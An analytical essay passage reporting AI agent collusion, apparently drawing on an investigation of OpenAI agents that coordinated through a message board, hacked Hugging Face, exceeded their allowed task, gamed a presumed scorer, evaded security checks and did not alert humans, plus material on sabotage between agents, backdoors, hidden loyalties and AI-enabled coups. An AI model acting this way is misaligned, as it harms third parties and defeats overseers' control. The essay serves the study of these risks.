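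There is little direct evidence on that point. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents jointly broke into another company's systems, and Anderson knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. But he notes that an agent probably had to be looking for a way to cheat before it came across the other agents, so the agents that knew what was happening were the least likely to object.

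Agents don't always take one another's side, either. In an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, which Anderson describes, several Claude agents worked on the same code with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. They tried to shut down their rivals, and some used malicious software for sabotage. The agents were fighting for their own tasks and not alerting anyone in charge, so this wasn't informing. But it counts against the idea that copies of a model will protect one another whatever their instructions.

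A plotter is also less likely to be reported if it approaches copies of itself. If one soldier in ten would inform, a plotter who approaches fifteen comrades has about a 21% chance of avoiding betrayal. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that a particular AI model is the kind that reports such approaches, and its copies behave alike, then an instance that approaches fifteen copies has a 90% chance of avoiding betrayal, because either all of them will report it or none will. Differences in context would lower this figure, but a copy of the plotter is still a poor choice of informer. Anderson therefore argues that the system doing the monitoring should always be a different model, ideally from a different family.

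Developers have one advantage over a security service because they can record the messages their instances exchange. A soldier's whispered proposal leaves no trace if the man who hears it keeps quiet, but a developer can read an instance's proposal weeks later, even if none of the copies that received it reported it.

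## AI instances that acted together, and who could turn a whole deployment

Over five days in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, all stored on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not link its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. Two of the researchers work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

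OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can break into a program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for a way around them. Some noticed that other agents were using the same software store. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

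By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Most of the agents in the tests never used the board, and those that did usually had impossible tasks, so the numbers don't show how many copies of a model would join any plot they came across.

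The agents were trying to pass a test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so much of what they did next was an effort to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

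### How leaders emerged

The agent that started the board wanted help and had no plan to lead anyone. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and far more of its computing budget left, so it could run for much longer. The founder sent it a file of notes on everything the others had tried. The second agent wrote that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and began assigning work.

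The instance had become a coordinator agent, assigning work to other instances, whether or not anyone had given it that role. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and 5% two days later, when other coordinators were busier. These figures are rough because they combine two ways of counting assignments. Agents that took its work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this instance. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to nearly half.

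Other agents became leaders by succeeding at something. The agent that made the main breakthrough against Hugging Face on 11 July soon began assigning parts of the attack to the others. The earlier coordinator also sent some assignments, but seems to have disengaged when the attack didn't turn up what it was looking for.

Only a small share of the messages were orders. The investigators sorted the messages automatically and found about 3,800 that coordinated work, for instance by claiming a task or telling others to stop. About 37,000 shared information or ideas, and 19,000 asked for something. Some of those requests were probably politely worded assignments. Even so, most agents seem to have used the board to find things out, and many chose their own work from what they read there.

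They also made rules. An agent could put a "hold" on something that others shared, or veto a plan. In one team, the agent in charge of a shared file disappeared. A teammate had its own copy but hesitated to install it, because the team allowed only one agent to make changes. The teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and installed its copy when no one objected. When the missing agent returned, it thanked its teammate. Elsewhere the veto offered less protection, because one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before carrying it out.

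On 13 July, an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off something nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 had posted keys by the end of the day. Lord Cornbury's officers had a similar worry when they asked to see his orders, but they wanted to know whether a superior had authorised him. A signature on the board showed only that a message came from the agent that had claimed a name, and it gave that agent no right to command.

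### Sacrifices for the group

Some of the agents' experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator often appointed recruiters to look for volunteers among agents with little budget left. Such an agent has a low S in the soldier's formula, because continuing its own task is worth little to it. Many volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer in a way the scorer would detect.

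Recruiters sometimes pressed other agents hard. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The reluctant agent wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget but that going ahead was fair, and it seems to have done so. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, also gave in after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

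The investigators describe no punishment for refusing, and at least one agent backed out without trouble. It had proposed a way for agents to send information about the scoring back to the board after they finished, and several others took the risk of trying it. Minutes before its own turn, the agent that had proposed the method decided it was too dangerous for its task and removed its version. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to free-ride on one another's work, but this case comes close to free-riding.

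### Why hundreds joined in one morning

Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Then one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and another repeated it and posted the result. Within hours, more than 90% were taking part. The 90% figure covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some may have taken part only briefly. It is consistent with the total of 700 participants out of 1,200 agents, because it leaves at most about 220 participants among the other 670 or so. Those other agents may have stopped too early or arrived too late.

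The rush may not have been one of Granovetter's cascades, though it looks like one. The message that showed others were joining also showed that the attack worked, so an agent that ignored what the others did would still have had a good reason to join at the same moment.

The investigators had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

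| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting passwords or computers that the group could use | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

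Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment. Most joined because they thought the attack would help with a problem they all had.

The sorting also helps with a disagreement about what the agents wanted. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the investigation, they thought that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Anderson also writes that they wanted the answers. Many did, but the main reason for about 60 of the 100 was information about the scorer, compared with about 30 for solutions or other agents' records.

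These counts may be unreliable because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check its work carefully. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An agent's written reasoning may also omit part of what led it to act, much as some Syrian deserters may have found it easier to mention conscience than fear.

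The other agents' behaviour could matter even when an agent didn't name it as a motive. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its instructions, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### The few that objected

Agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators describe one that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access the group had stolen. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A fourth vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third obeyed.

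None of them tried to tell a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it, which is consistent with Anderson's statement that he knew of no attempt. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report and didn't look for one, and one of these noted that there was no user to notify. A few took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

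If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none would do so is about one in 170,000. The agents were therefore either much less likely than 1% to report or far from independent. Both are likely, because nearly all were copies of one model and most had come to the board while looking for a way to cheat. They also had nowhere obvious to report to. A soldier who wants to inform on his comrades can find a security officer, and the experiment would have been fairer to the agents if they had known of a similar channel.

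### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped. The attack then faded, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Many of the followers stopped when the leaders did, so this doesn't show that stopping the leaders is enough to end a revolt. Nobody has established why they stopped, though the investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The attack had also revealed little of use about the scorer, so agents that were still running had less reason to continue. Testing whether the leaders mattered would require stopping those eleven and leaving all the other agents running.

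Later events count somewhat against the idea. On 13 July, another agent became an important coordinator, mainly of work against OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's report, agents running a different model found material that the earlier ones had left in the software store and used it to regain control there. An army that loses a general may also lose plans he kept to himself, but the agents had written down most of their plans where a successor could find them.

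### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had agreed on seven questions with the company. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

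Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the agreed period began on 26 June, but they saw almost nothing from before 7 July, so the difference is small. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything more harmful.

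The tests also lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. Anderson writes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems, but OpenAI says the agents ran without its products' automatic review and filters that block hacking, while some of its security tools still worked. On 27 June, one of these tools raised an alert about earlier agents. Staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the software store as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave under full monitoring, but it shows that people can receive a warning and fail to understand it.

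### Training that teaches agents to follow

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes subagent training played an important part. This training teaches a model to carry out tasks for an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a large job. OpenAI thinks the training made the agents more inclined to defer to one another. OpenAI also writes in its technical report that it had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration among many agents. One researcher also suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could explain the behaviour.

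One of the agents that a recruiter pressed wrote that it should obey the collective, which fits this explanation. A model that has learned to accept work from an orchestrator may treat a confident message from any agent the same way, because it can't tell from the message who appointed the sender. But only a quarter of the agents in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment, so deference explains only part of the attack. A better test would compare a model that had this training with an otherwise identical model that hadn't.

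Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved somewhat similarly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published findings on it in August 2026. As Anderson describes them, instances of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. During the tests, the model also pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. He suspects that Anthropic uses similar subagent training, though the company has not confirmed it. If that training caused the behavior at both companies, he would be less worried than if the agents had learned more generally that colluding works.

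Agents can also behave worse in an official team than alone. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In all 12, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

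Nobody had ordered the teams to behave badly. Each agent concentrated on its own part of the job, and often none of them considered the whole. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but other agents ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. Teams arranged as a hierarchy behaved much like teams of equals, which suggests that a leader was not the main cause. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, so the problem doesn't seem to be a fixed property of teams.

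### Misalignment or ordinary teamwork

People disagree about whether the July incident was misalignment or misplaced teamwork. Developers want agents to share what they learn and put the group's task ahead of their own, and the agents on the board did both. They also mostly didn't try to hide from people. The investigators found that the agents reasoned a great deal about how to fool the scorer and get past automatic security checks, but very little about how to deceive humans. On the teamwork view, "collusion" is cooperation that people dislike, and developers can't easily remove the ability to collude without damaging the ability to cooperate.

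The case for misalignment is that each agent was instructed to use only the intended flaw, and many agents wrote that what they were doing was not allowed. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company still treats its problem as mostly prosaic.

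Both descriptions can be right. The agents cooperated in an ordinary way towards an aim that nobody had intended, so they were misaligned. But the aim was small. They wanted to pass the test, and there is no sign that they cared about anything beyond it. Anderson expects future groups to be more ambitious, because an agent with a large goal needs more help and will recruit more widely. He accepts that the evidence from July is mixed, since this group kept to its modest goal throughout.

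Calling it ordinary teamwork is not very reassuring in any case, because unit defection also depends on soldiers' ordinary habit of obeying their officers.

### Who could give the order

Three things might play the commander's part in an AI deployment: a change in training that alters the weights all the instances share, a coordinator agent that directs the other instances, or a person who secretly controls the model. The table compares them.

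| | Altered weights | Coordinator agent | Person with hidden control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reach every instance? | Yes | Only those that read its messages | Yes, through the weights or standing instructions |
| Can it choose the moment? | Only if training has added a trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Can it change the plan? | No | Yes | Yes, if the instances can receive new orders |
| Do the instances have to be persuaded? | No | Yes, unless they have learned to obey it | No, if the control works |
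| What would stop it? | Withdrawing or retraining the model | Stopping the agent, unless another takes over | Removing the person's access and repairing the model |

#### Weights altered in training

An officer who plans to defect has to trust at least a few subordinates. A change to a model's weights reaches every copy without a conversation that anyone could report. But the change doesn't give the instances a plan for acting together, and instances with the same new disposition may get a chance to act on it on different days. The closest military comparison is drill, which prepares soldiers to respond alike but still requires someone to give the order.

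The July agents may have had some drill of this kind. According to OpenAI's report, the first message board appeared in May, during training, and the research model had trained while such boards were in use. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI erased the old messages on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the software store. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had new boards by the following evening.

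The copies may therefore have learned to look for one another. But the idea isn't hard to come up with. The agent that left the first note in May had no earlier board to learn from. The founder of the main July board didn't know that others had started one five hours earlier, and its reasoning shows that it worked out the idea itself. Training may have made a board more likely, but not been necessary for one.

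Someone who altered a model's weights could train it to change its behaviour when it sees a trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. In a deployment, every instance that saw the new date could change on the same day. The researchers planted this trigger on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would acquire one by accident. Anyone else who planted one would be in the position of a commander, able to turn many instances at once through their shared weights.

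A developer can respond by switching off every copy it runs, but it first has to know where they all are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

#### A coordinator agent

The July coordinator set aims, divided up the work and appointed subordinates, as officers do. But it started with no authority. It couldn't pay or punish anyone, it had to recruit in public, and 21 of the 30 sampled agents had received no work that traced back to it. It was closer to a delegate at the Nore in 1797, who had to keep the crews' support, than to General Zeng at Changchun.

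A developer or customer can give an agent the authority that this one lacked. If a company makes one agent the orchestrator of a large job, the subagents have good reason to follow its instructions, and each may see only a small part of the work. A misaligned orchestrator could then use subagents that don't share its aims, as many of Pan's soldiers followed him to the Chinese Communists without sharing their politics.

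People have already used AI systems in this way. Anderson describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to divide the work into harmless-looking tasks that other Claude agents carried out. The commander was human, but the same method would work for an AI orchestrator with its own aims. Lord Cornbury's plan failed because his officers could see where the column was going, whereas a subagent that receives one piece of a task may be unable to tell what the whole task is for.

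How far an improper order travels depends on how often agents refuse it. Suppose that an orchestrator directs ten subagents, each of which directs ten workers, and that every agent refuses 10% of the time. A worker acts only if its supervisor passes on the order and the worker also obeys, so on average 81 of the 100 workers act:

0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81

If every agent refuses half the time, the average falls to 25. But an orchestrator that can start new subagents may simply replace those that refuse, which is easier than having a division commander detained, as Zeng did. If the subagents are copies, the result may also be far from the average, because nearly all of them may obey or nearly all may refuse.

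#### A person with hidden control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems replace enough of them, a small group might be able to seize power without their help.

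The report describes three dangers. Leaders of a government or company could make AI systems openly loyal to themselves. A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. Or somebody could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve everyone but advance that person's interests when it matters. A senior figure at a developer might plant such a loyalty in one model. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually perhaps to the systems that a country's armed forces use.

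Such a person resembles a defecting general more closely than altered weights or a coordinator agent do, because he has his own purpose, chooses when to act and can bargain with other people. His task would be easier than a general's in one respect, because training would already have determined how instances with a hidden loyalty would respond, and he would not need to persuade them. Zeng's soldiers could have refused to follow him, as French conscripts refused to follow the generals in Algiers.

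A general's men know him and may go on obeying him after his government dismisses him. A hidden loyalty in a model lasts only while that model stays in use or passes the loyalty on to another. It also has to survive retraining by colleagues who don't know it is there. Because every copy has the same loyalty, finding it in one reveals it in all of them. Whoever planted it also needs a way to identify himself to the instances that others can't imitate or notice. The agents on the message board had a simpler form of this problem when they couldn't tell who had sent an instruction.

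In a cruder case in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. That one edit changed how the chatbot behaved across the network. People noticed quickly because many of the answers were absurd, but a loyalty that affected a chatbot's behaviour only rarely would be much harder to spot.

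In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. An army that buys its AI systems from a private developer could be in the same position as the fourth team.
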